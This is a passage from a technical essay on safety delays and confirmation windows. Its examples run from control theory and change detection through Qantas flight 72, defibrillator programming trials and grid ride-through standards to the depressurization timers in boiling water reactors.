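Weaker correction allows a longer delay, but the limit never reaches 1 ÷ a, which is 14.4 seconds in this example. At the shortest delay that makes the process unstable, the deviation swings back and forth at a constant size, with some frequency ω. The delayed correction has to cancel the growth, so k cos(ωτ) = a, and sustain the swing, so k sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle in radians, so ω/a is larger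 than ωτ, which means that a × τ is less than 1. Once a × τ reaches 1, proportional feedback cannot stabilize the process at any strength.

Kunisch and Rodrigues propose a more sophisticated controller, which can do better by using a model to predict where the process will be when the correction arrives and responding to that prediction. This suits a mandatory delay, because the designer knows its length in advance. But any error in the starting estimate grows along with the process. By the time the correction arrives, the error is 2.7 times as large if a × τ is 1 and 20 times as large if it is 3. The prediction also doesn't account for disturbances during the wait.

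If the delay is uncertain, one controller has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, prove that for controllers with fixed, linear rules this maximum is finite if the process grows exponentially or oscillates without dying away when left alone. There is no limit for processes that settle by themselves, because a controller that does nothing leaves them stable (*Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, 2018). Such a controller also corrects nothing, so the lack of a limit doesn't mean that a long delay is harmless.

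### Where a fixed delay fits

A fixed delay suits a single action that leaves the system in a safe state, provided the delay fits within the time budget. There may be enough time with a slowly heating reactor, but almost certainly not with an overspeeding compressor. Slow loops around stable processes can also tolerate a fixed delay if it is well within their delay margin. A fast loop cannot, and neither can a loop restraining a runaway process, unless the delay is short compared with the time the deviation takes to grow.

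Designers can often avoid the problem by putting the delay outside the feedback loop. For example, a controller can keep correcting a reactor's temperature without added delay while a timer postpones the separate decision to shut the reactor down. But designers can easily overlook that a person who watches the result and adjusts to it also forms a loop.

*In-Flight Evaluation of Pure Time Delays in Pitch and Roll* (Berry, 1985) describes NASA flight tests in which engineers added 20 to 200 milliseconds of delay to the signals from the pilot's stick in an F-8 fighter, which already had a lag of about 130 milliseconds. They left the computer's stabilizing loop unchanged. Even so, with 60 milliseconds added, a gust near the ground led one pilot into a rolling oscillation as each correction overshot. With 140 milliseconds added, another oscillation occurred in formation flying, and pilot comments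 indicated that the only way to avoid it was to give up the task.

The four pilots knew which delay they had selected, which could have influenced their ratings, but instruments also recorded the oscillations. In normal landings in calm air, the added delay affected the ratings much less. Tests in those conditions alone would have overstated the delay the aircraft could tolerate in gusts.

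## Waiting to confirm that a reading is real

A time budget sets the longest delay a system can allow. A shorter wait is enough if further readings can distinguish a real event from a false one in that time.

The simplest confirmation window requires several alarming readings in a row. Suppose a sensor gives a false alarming reading with probability p, and its errors are independent, so that one false reading makes the next neither more nor less likely to be false. The chance that k readings in a row are all false is then

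p × p × ... × p = p<sup>k</sup>

A real event that keeps producing alarming readings passes the test within k sampling intervals. If each reading has probability p of being a false alarm, the average number of readings until k false alarms occur in a row is (1/p<sup>k</sup> − 1) ÷ (1 − p). The table gives the results for a sensor that takes one reading per second, with p equal to 1 percent.

| Alarming readings required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Longest delay for a lasting event |
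|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1 s |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 2 s |
| 3 | 12 days | 3 s |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 4 s |

Each extra second makes false alarms about 100 times rarer, which is well worth the delay for most systems. Waiting is less worthwhile if the sensor also misses real events. If a real event produces an alarming reading only half the time, getting three in a row takes 14 readings on average, because every miss resets the count to zero. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring, for example, 18 alarming readings out of the last 24.

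### The shortest possible average wait

Counting the readings above an alarm threshold ignores how far above it they are. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running score instead. In *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Veeravalli and Banerjee contrast this with Walter Shewhart's older control charts, which use each measurement separately and can be slow to detect small changes.

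Page's method needs two descriptions of the readings, one for normal conditions and one for conditions after the change. Each new reading x adds to the score W the logarithm of how much more likely x is after the change than before it:

new W = max(0, old W + ln[f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x)])

Here f₀(x) is the likelihood of the reading x in normal conditions, and f₁(x) is its likelihood after the change. The score never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches a set threshold.

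If readings follow a bell curve and an event raises their average by one standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter), the logarithm is x − 0.5, where x is the number of standard deviations a reading is above the normal average. The score therefore falls by an average of 0.5 per reading in normal conditions, so it stays near zero, and rises by an average of 0.5 per reading after the event.

In 1971 Gary Lorden posed the problem of finding the fastest rule among all those whose false alarms are, on average, at least a given time apart. Lorden measured speed by the average delay in the worst case, as if an adversary who could see the readings had picked the worst moment for the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, describes the proof that Page's method approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides later proved that it is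 exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. The least average delay, in readings, is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the average amount each reading adds to the score after the change, 0.5 in this example. For one false alarm in 10,000 readings, the delay is 9.2 ÷ 0.5, or about 18 readings. For one in a million, it is 13.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 28. Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the delay by only about nine readings. The formula leaves out a roughly constant correction, so the exact average delays differ by a few readings.

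The next table compares Page's method with simpler rules for the same one-standard-deviation shift. Each rule's threshold gives one false alarm in 10,000 readings.

| Rule | Average readings to detect the shift |
|---|---|
| One reading at least 3.7 standard deviations above normal | 305 |
| Three in a row at least 1.7 above normal | 84 |
| Twelve in a row just above the normal average | 46 |
| Page's running score | 18 |

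Requiring repeated readings is much better than acting on a single extreme one, but even a well-chosen run of readings takes more than twice as long as the running score to detect a shift. These differences shrink when the shift is large. For a shift of four standard deviations, the single-reading rule needs fewer than two readings on average, so the other methods can't be much faster.

The size of the shift usually affects the delay more than the false-alarm target does, because the information in each reading grows with the square of the shift. Halving the shift from one standard deviation to half of one raises the delay from 18 readings to 74. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see. Detecting it took about 500 readings, even with a threshold that allowed many false alarms.

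A running score ends the wait early when the evidence is strong, whereas a fixed confirmation window lasts the same time however clear the event is. However, the designer of a running score has to know in advance what readings the event will produce. Some versions work without that knowledge by estimating the size of the change as they go, and they approach the same delay, but they need to store past readings and do more computation. A fixed window is also easier to test and to write into a rule.

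A system can shorten its wait by sampling faster, but only while each reading brings new information. Two readings a thousandth of a second apart often share the same error, so the second adds little. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory behind the formula to readings that depend on one another, where the delay depends on how fast new information accumulates.

### Qantas flight 72

Even a rare stuck-sensor fault limits how much repeated readings can reduce errors. Suppose that 1 percent of readings are false, and one in a hundred of those comes from a fault that lasts for minutes. Requiring three consecutive readings before acting reduces random errors to about one in a million, but the lasting fault still produces a false run about once in 10,000 readings, and requiring more readings barely helps. Adding sensors may not help either, because a single grid disturbance can give many solar inverters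 the same false frequency reading.

An intermittent fault can defeat a window more subtly. On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dives to a flaw in how the flight computers filtered repeated false readings.

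The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down. That afternoon one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, mixed in with correct ones. The other two worked normally for the whole flight.

The computers compared the three values 25 times a second and ran two timers. If one unit's value differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computers ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. They normally used the average of two of the units. As soon as either of those two gave a deviant value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next values from the two units without comparing them with the third or limiting how far the average could jump.

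This filter could handle a single spike, a sudden lasting error and most patterns of repeated spikes. It failed when one spike started the hold and cleared within a second, and another was present as the hold ended. The computers then accepted the second spike as a genuine reading.

Before the first dive, the true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6. The average was about 26 degrees, which triggered an immediate nose-down correction. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The captain pulled back at once, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft dived again. Its nose dropped to 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and it lost 400 feet.

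The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Among the people whose position investigators could establish, 7 percent of those wearing seat belts needed hospital treatment, compared with 52 percent of those out of their seats.

### Why the filter trusted the second spike

Airbus added the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the filter after a test flight in December 1991. Two sensors on the same side of an A340 had given similar wrong values for a time, and the computers had rejected the correct value from the other side. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a fast manoeuvre. For the same reason, the computers had to take a fresh reading before they could start another hold, so they accepted whatever value arrived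 at that moment.

Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience each flight had very few. The flaw hardly matters if spikes are rare and independent. With one spike an hour, each lasting 0.4 seconds (the shortest duration consistent with simulations of the spike behind the first dive), the chance that another spike would be present when the hold ended is about 1 in 9,000. On flight 72, a recorder that sampled the angle only once a second recorded 29 spikes of the same size in about 12 minutes. At that rate, the chance is about 1 in 60 for every spike that starts a hold. The true spike rate was probably higher, because the recorder would have missed spikes between samples.

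The one-second timer that should have removed the faulty unit had the same weakness as an unlatched fire timer with a flickering signal. Each spike ended in less than a second, so the unit stayed in use. It was still producing spikes when the aircraft landed, about 50 minutes after the first spike.

A confirmation window before the automatic response would have helped. One of the two corrections behind the first dive took effect immediately at cruising height, but below 500 feet it required a large angle to persist for two seconds. Spikes from a single unit could not have met that condition, because the computers would reject a unit whose error lasted more than a second.

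For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so one faulty unit could not cause a large error. For the angle of attack, they averaged the values from two units because of where the sensors were on the fuselage. When a sensor's errors are likely to repeat, a reading from a separate, working sensor is usually more useful than another reading from the same one.

Airbus's new software removed the 1.2-second hold. It also ignores a unit for the rest of the flight if its values repeatedly jump, even if each jump is brief. According to the ATSB, the old filter was generally very effective, and this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw had caused a dive. The same unit had apparently produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Investigators never established what triggered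 the fault.

### Randomised trials in implanted defibrillators

Implanted defibrillators provide unusually good evidence about waiting because researchers have randomly assigned patients to shorter and longer delays. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that a device starts treatment when the heart exceeds a set rate for a set time. The device can first try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small, painless pulses that may interrupt the rhythm, and give a shock if that fails. Therapy is inappropriate if the rhythm was not a dangerous one from the lower chambers. It is appropriate but unnecessary if the rhythm was a dangerous type but would have stopped by itself.

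Doctors long assumed that every fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers needed immediate treatment. PREPARE, a non-randomised study, was an early challenge to this assumption. De Sensi and colleagues report that 9 percent of its patients received shocks in the first year with longer detection times and less aggressive settings, compared with 17 percent of patients without these settings.

The largest test of a deliberately long delay was MADIT-RIT, published in 2012 and funded by Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators. Its 1,500 patients were at risk of a dangerous rhythm and had just received their first defibrillator. The conventional group had short delays, the high-rate group received no treatment below 200 beats per minute, and the delayed group had delays of up to a minute. The group sizes and percentages in the table come from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction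 in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming*, and the hazard ratios come from its *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)*. A hazard ratio of 0.21 means the event occurred at 21 percent of the rate in the conventional group. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
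|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Delay at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | no therapy | 60 s |
| Delay at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Delay at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Hazard ratio, inappropriate therapy | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Hazard ratio, death | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
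| Hazard ratio, fainting | – | 1.32 (0.71–2.47) | 1.09 (0.58–2.05) |

The drop in inappropriate therapy is large and beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Only 71 patients died during an average follow-up of 1.4 years, and the result for the delayed group just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It is also unclear why fewer patients died. Shocks can injure the heart, but the number of inappropriate shocks fell only from 31 to 14 in the high-rate group and 15 in the delayed group. Inappropriate pacing fell much further, from 104 to 20 and 25 respectively. The American College of Cardiology review suggests that such pacing may do more harm than doctors had thought.

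Fainting is the most obvious risk of treating a real arrhythmia late. The trial found no significant increase in fainting, but its confidence intervals are wide enough to include a doubling in either group, so it does not show that waiting is harmless.

### A higher threshold or a longer wait

The high-rate group did at least as well as the delayed group, although its longest wait was only 2.5 seconds. Raising the threshold to 200 beats per minute excluded the heart rates at which exercise and upper-chamber rhythms most often resemble a dangerous rhythm. The higher threshold is also simpler to program, and the American College of Cardiology review recommends that doctors consider it. But a dangerous rhythm below that rate gets no treatment, whereas the delayed setting would have treated it after a minute.

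The trial does not separate the two methods cleanly. Above 200 beats per minute, the high-rate group also waited 1.5 seconds longer than the conventional group. Between 200 and 249 beats per minute, the delayed group, but not the conventional group, had software switched on to distinguish upper-chamber from lower-chamber rhythms. Some of the delayed group's benefit may therefore have come from better checking during the wait.

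Schuger, Daubert and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the role of antitachycardia pacing in fast ventricular arrhythmias*, isolated the effect of time better by studying only lower-chamber rhythms of at least 200 beats per minute. They reported 3.4 seconds between detection and therapy in the conventional group, 4.9 in the high-rate group and 14.4 in the delayed group.

| Time before therapy | Patients treated | Patients whose final therapy was a shock |
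|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| 4.9 s | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| 14.4 s | 4.7% | 3.3% |

A longer wait cut the share of patients treated by more than half, because many rhythms stopped on their own, but the share who received a shock hardly changed. A good confirmation window should work this way, preventing unnecessary treatment while still allowing necessary treatment.

p<sup>k</sup> is also a poor model of how long abnormal heart rhythms last. Waiting an extra 1.5 seconds cut the share of patients treated by 43 percent. If every further 1.5 seconds had done the same, only about 0.2 percent of patients would still have needed treatment at 14.4 seconds, but the actual figure was 4.7 percent. This is probably because many of the rhythms stop within seconds and some do not stop at all, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early.

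### Counting heartbeats

The ADVANCE III trial, reported in *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013), tested a shorter extension of the wait, measured in heartbeats. It compared devices that required 18 of the last 24 intervals between beats to be fast with devices that required 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats per minute, an interval lasts 0.3 seconds, so the minimum wait rises from 5.4 to 9 seconds. The wait is shorter when the heart beats faster, which is suitable because faster rhythms tend to be more urgent.

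According to Cardiovascular Business, the trial randomised 1,902 patients and followed them for a median of 12 months. The long-detection group had significantly less pacing and fewer shocks overall. MDedge reports that this group also had fewer inappropriate shocks, and 42 hospitalisations per 100 person-years compared with 52 in the other group. Fainting was more common with long detection, at 3.1 cases per 100 person-years compared with 1.9, though the difference was not statistically significant.

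The American College of Cardiology's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) describes a separate analysis of the 545 patients with single-chamber devices, which sense only one chamber of the heart. Long detection also reduced deaths in that group. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than a result from a whole trial, but it is consistent with MADIT-RIT.

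A longer count can also make a real emergency harder to recognise. Ventricular fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm that stops the circulation, produces small, irregular electrical signals, some of which a device may miss. Suppose the device registers 60 percent of intervals as fast and its misses are random. A given set of 24 intervals would then contain the required 18 fast ones about 10 percent of the time, while a set of 40 would contain the required 30 about 4 percent of the time. The device keeps checking, so it may still detect the fibrillation, but detection will probably take longer with the longer count.

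The review *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites case reports in which undiagnosed slow lower-chamber rhythms led to worsening heart failure, respiratory failure and, in one report, acute liver failure. Case reports cannot show how often this happens. The review also reports that pooled analyses of the randomised trials found lower mortality with longer detection times and no increase in fainting.

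### How doctors program the devices now

Recommended defibrillator settings changed after MADIT-RIT. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, an analysis of Japanese registries, describes the earlier practice of starting treatment for slower dangerous rhythms at 150 to 170 beats per minute. Under the later recommendation, the device should treat rhythms above a threshold of 200 to 250 with pacing and a shock. For rhythms between 170 and that threshold, it should either wait 60 seconds before treating or only record the rhythm.

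Some doctors have set the treatment threshold even higher. *The Very-High-Rate Registry* followed more than 500 patients whose defibrillators treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that about 2 percent of them received inappropriate therapy each year, and that the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, so it cannot show that 220 is better than 200.

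These settings have not eliminated inappropriate shocks. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* puts the rate with modern programming at 7 percent of patients over four years. It notes that heart rate is an imperfect guide to how well a patient is coping, since the condition of the heart also matters, and proposes asking the patient through a phone app. A conscious patient could then give the device information that it might not get from another ten seconds of heartbeats, but, as with the defibrillator vest, treatment could not depend on getting an answer.

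## Delays before disconnecting from the power grid

A solar plant that disconnects on a false reading reduces the power supply for everyone on its grid, whereas a defibrillator that acts on one harms a single patient. Many other plants may also get the same false reading at the same moment and disconnect too.

Equipment disconnects, or trips, to protect itself and the people near it, so disconnecting early is the cautious choice for any one machine. High voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, and abnormal frequency can damage turbines. If a small generator keeps feeding a line that the utility has switched off, which engineers call islanding, it could electrocute a repair crew.

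Disconnecting power plants can endanger the grid as a whole. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. If supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below normal, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Plants that trip, or disconnect automatically, on low frequency make the shortage worse, which lowers the frequency further and trips more plants. Voltage can have the same kind of feedback. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, generators tripped on high voltage, which pushed the voltage even higher.

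The remedy is ride-through, staying connected through a brief disturbance instead of disconnecting at once. The definition that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) also requires a plant to keep operating, so staying connected without delivering power does not count. A ride-through rule is a mandatory delay on disconnecting. Like a railway timer, it permits the action once the time runs out but does not require it.

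### The Blue Cut fire

On August 16, 2016, a wildfire in California's Cajon Pass reached a corridor of high-voltage power lines and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid reliability rules, investigated. According to its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), the most serious fault occurred at 11:45 a.m., between two wires of a 500,000-volt line. Protective equipment cleared it in about 42 milliseconds, as intended. Clearing the fault did not disconnect any solar plants, but solar output still fell by 1,178 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

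Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters turn into the alternating current that the grid uses. An inverter has to stay in step with the grid's voltage wave, and it calculates the frequency from that wave. The fault shifted and distorted the wave, so one model of inverter calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and disconnected within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle. These disconnections accounted for about 700 megawatts of the lost solar power. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, and the loss of solar power caused that drop.

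A simplified calculation shows how a sudden shift in the wave can look like a change in frequency:

apparent change = (shift ÷ 360 degrees) ÷ measuring time

Suppose the wave slips back by 18 degrees, a twentieth of a cycle. Measured over one cycle, or a sixtieth of a second, the frequency appears to drop by 3 hertz, to 57. Over six cycles the apparent drop is 0.5 hertz, and over five seconds it is 0.01 hertz.

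The inverters tripped so quickly partly because their manufacturer misread the standard in force, PRC-024-2, which listed how long generators had to stay connected at each frequency. For the western grid, the entry for 57 hertz and below was "instantaneous trip". NERC meant that a plant was allowed to trip immediately, but the manufacturer thought it had to. Many large solar plants also had default settings from a 2003 standard for small generators on local lines, where islanding was the main concern.

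Roughly 450 more megawatts were lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Inverters supplying another 100 megawatts tripped on excess current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet established.

The manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed to add a five-second delay before a low-frequency trip and a two-second delay before a high-frequency one. Five seconds is about 120 times the length of the fault, so a false reading of this kind has ample time to clear. They also shortened the wait before a tripped inverter restarts from about five minutes to 150 seconds.

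### The trips that remained in 2017

After the Blue Cut fault, owners' replies to a NERC alert showed that more than 6,200 megawatts of solar capacity, 37 percent of the total reported, could trip because of the same error. By October 9, 2017, the manufacturer had added the delay to over 97 percent of its inverters on California's transmission grid.

That day another wildfire, Canyon 2, caused two faults near Los Angeles. Both were between two wires and lasted about 48 milliseconds, so they were a fair test of the change. *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and WECC, the western grid's reliability body, found no trips caused by false frequency readings. But solar output still fell by 682 megawatts after the first fault and 937 after the second.

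Most of the inverters that tripped did so because of high voltage. One recording shows the voltage exceeding 1.4 times its normal peak for about a millisecond. PRC-024-2 allowed an immediate trip at 1.2 times normal, but engineers intended that limit for a voltage averaged over the wave, and the inverters applied it to raw samples. Other inverters tripped after briefly losing synchronization with the grid's voltage wave. A third group tripped when direct current flowed backward, and stayed off for an average of 81 minutes because someone had to reset them by hand. NERC and WECC considered these reverse currents unlikely to damage anything.

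Any one of an inverter's many protective functions can disconnect it. The five-second delay applied only to the frequency protection, so the other functions could still disconnect the plant immediately.

The grid needs plants to wait a long time before disconnecting but to recover quickly, so the investigators also changed their advice on momentary cessation. After Blue Cut, NERC had recommended that inverters restore their output within five seconds. Later simulations showed that the grid could become unstable over a wide area if recovery took more than half a second. The 2018 report therefore recommended that existing inverters recover within half a second and that new ones not use momentary cessation.

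### Reading a no-trip curve

Inverters kept tripping in later disturbances. In 2023, FERC cited 12 NERC reports on how inverters had behaved and ordered a stricter standard. NERC responded with PRC-029-1, *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources*. The table gives its voltage limits for solar plants and batteries.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time before the plant may trip |
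|---|---|
| Above 120% | none |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 s |
| Above 105%, up to 110% | 30 minutes |
| 90% to 105% | may not trip |
| 70% to just under 90% | 6 s |
| 50% to just under 70% | 3 s |
| 25% to just under 50% | 1.2 s |
| Below 25% | 0.32 s |

The wait gets shorter as the voltage moves further from normal. A fault that pulls the voltage down to 40 percent for 60 milliseconds uses up a twentieth of the 1.2-second wait. Below 10 percent, an inverter may stop supplying current if necessary to avoid tripping, but it must start again within five cycles of the voltage recovering. Once the voltage is back to normal, the plant generally has one second to restore its power.

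The timer adds up separate dips, but only those within any 10-second period. A plant may also trip after more than four departures from the normal range within 10 seconds.

A plant must stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for at least 299 seconds if it is outside that range but still between 57 and 61.8 hertz. The old western minimum at 57.2 hertz was 0.75 seconds, so plants there must now wait about 400 times as long.

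Other clauses address the failures in California. A plant must not trip on a voltage reading filtered over less than one cycle, or on a single-point frequency reading. Within the required zone, it must not trip because it has lost step with the grid's voltage wave. Below 57 hertz, PRC-029-1 does not require the five-second delay, and a plant may trip as soon as it has a valid measurement.

The standard took effect on October 1, 2026, the date reported in *July 2025 Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities* (Henry, 2025). Smaller plants outside NERC's definition of the bulk electric system have until January 1, 2027, according to pv magazine. HSI's *Understanding NERC PRC-029-1 and PRC-030-1* explains that these dates apply to a plant's design. The owner must prove that the plant performs properly in real disturbances only after installing recording equipment. A revised PRC-024 continues to govern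 the protection settings of conventional generators.

### When waiting could damage the equipment

Plant owners object that staying connected can damage their hardware. Some wind farms, for example, send power to the grid through a direct-current link. When the grid's voltage dips, the grid cannot absorb all the power the turbines keep producing, so resistors called choppers turn the surplus into heat. Owners told FERC that some of these links would risk heat damage if they had to meet the whole ride-through curve.

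A long, shallow voltage dip can heat the choppers more than a short, deep one. In a hypothetical 1,000-megawatt link that can carry no more than its normal current, the turbines keep running at full power during a dip. If the grid voltage drops to zero, the choppers have to absorb 1,000 megawatts for 0.32 seconds, or 320 megajoules. If it drops only to 70 percent, the surplus is 300 megawatts, but it lasts six seconds and totals 1,800 megajoules.

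Older inverters can be hard to update. After Blue Cut, one manufacturer told NERC that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when voltage is below 90 percent of normal. Some other manufacturers had gone out of business, leaving nobody to update their inverters' software.

Owners warned that strict rules would make the grid less reliable by forcing plants to retire early and developers to cancel projects. Ørsted, a wind developer, asked FERC to send the standard back. Louisiana's utility regulator worried instead that exemptions for old plants would undermine reliability.

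FERC approved the standard with a narrow exemption. To qualify, a plant must have been in service by the effective date, and its owner must show that hardware causes the limit and that no software update or change of settings can fix it. The exemption covers only the parts of the curve that the hardware cannot meet, and it ends when the owner replaces that hardware. FERC also told NERC to reconsider the direct-current links and the projects whose developers had ordered equipment years ahead.

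NERC responded with a revision, PRC-029-2, which passed its final industry ballot on August 7, 2026, according to *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026). According to Stradford (2026), of the consultancy TRC, the draft put to the ballot would extend the exemption to later plants if the developer had contracted for the limiting equipment before September 1, 2025, and had a grid connection agreement by October 1, 2026.

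The owners have a reasonable case, because they pay for a damaged inverter while everyone on the grid benefits from waiting. For the same reason, a voluntary delay would be unreliable. But exempt plants with the same model of equipment could trip together, so the amount of capacity that shares a weakness matters more than the number of exemptions. FERC ordered a study of the effect on reliability, due in 2029 on the original timetable.

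### Data centres that leave together

Large data centres can cause the opposite imbalance. When they detect abnormal voltage, they switch to on-site batteries and generators. Their servers keep running, so an unnecessary switch does them little harm, but it suddenly leaves the grid with too much power.

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire came loose on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings on the incident from the grid operator, PJM, and the local utility, Dominion. Circuit breakers cleared the fault within three cycles, then reconnected the line several times to test whether the fault was gone, but it persisted. Within about 25 seconds of the first fault, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts had disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect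 about a minute later. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, its largest ever of this kind.

The frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. The chair of its operating committee said the data centres were disconnecting too early, and compared the problem with the earlier one in solar and wind plants.

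An event in the same area on July 10, 2024, suggests that some data centres respond to the number of voltage dips as well as their depth. It began when a lightning arrestor failed. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reported that 60 data centres disconnected. According to POWER Magazine, six faults, none longer than 66 milliseconds, reduced the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Most of the lasting loss of load, about 1,260 megawatts, came on the third dip. By then the voltage had been low for no more than 0.2 seconds in total, and PRC-029-1 would have required a solar plant to stay connected.

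No such minimum yet applies to data centres across the United States. On July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027 (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center*, 2026). The first set passed its final ballot in October. It would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

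The drafts of NERC's first set dealt with connection studies, data, communication and monitoring. Wharton expected minimum ride-through times to follow in 2027. A draft NERC paper recommends adapting the voltage limits developed in Texas. Those limits were still a proposal when the state's grid operator presented them in *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026). By November, the first facilities built to the new Texas standard were about to come online, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, a supplier with a commercial interest in such rules. It is not yet known how the facilities behave in a real fault.

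## Time for people to check an alarm in nuclear reactors and missile forces

Ride-through rules allow time for a false reading to clear on its own. Other delays give people time to check whether an alarm is real. Boiling water reactors, for example, have a delay of up to two minutes before an emergency step that vents steam from the reactor.

A boiling water reactor makes steam in the same vessel that holds its fuel, at about 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it has to stay under water. If the high-pressure pumps fail, low-pressure pumps can take over, but they cannot push water into a vessel at full pressure. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, one set of these pumps can inject water only when the pressure in the vessel is no more than 289 psi above the pressure around it, according to PBAPS UFSAR's *Core Standby Cooling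 Systems*, a chapter of the plant's safety report.

The automatic depressurization system opens relief valves (five at Peach Bottom) and vents the steam into a pool. This uses up water that the fuel needs, so it helps only if the low-pressure pumps are ready to replace that water. Depressurizing is unnecessary if a high-pressure pump is about to refill the vessel.

### Two minutes before the valves open

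In a study responding to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), BWR Owners' Group (1982), which represents companies that own these reactors, set out the usual sequence:

1. Pressure rises in the drywell, the chamber around the vessel, typically because a pipe is leaking steam.
2. The water in the vessel falls to a low level known as Level 1.
3. A further check confirms that the water is also below the higher level at which the reactor should already have shut down.
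4. A timer starts. The typical setting is 120 seconds, which is also the maximum.
5. When the timer expires, the valves open if a low-pressure pump is running.

The drywell pressure signal latches, so it stays on even if the pressure falls again. The water-level signal doesn't latch, and the timer resets if the water rises above Level 1 before the time runs out. This difference is sensible because a fall in pressure doesn't mean a broken pipe has been fixed, whereas there is no longer a reason to vent once the water level recovers.

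The timer allows time to confirm that action is needed and to cancel it if it isn't. Richards, Lashley and colleagues (2023), in *TSTF Response to NRC Request for Additional Information on TSTF-592, Revision 0*, explain that the timer gives a high-pressure system time to restore the water level. According to the Peach Bottom report, it also lets the operator cancel a signal that other control-room information shows to be false or unneeded.

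The pump check protects against venting with no replacement water. In the standard designs that Richards and colleagues describe, two pressure channels monitor each low-pressure pump, and the check is satisfied when both channels on any one pump show that it is running. The check doesn't prove that water will reach the fuel, since a valve further along the pipe could still be shut.

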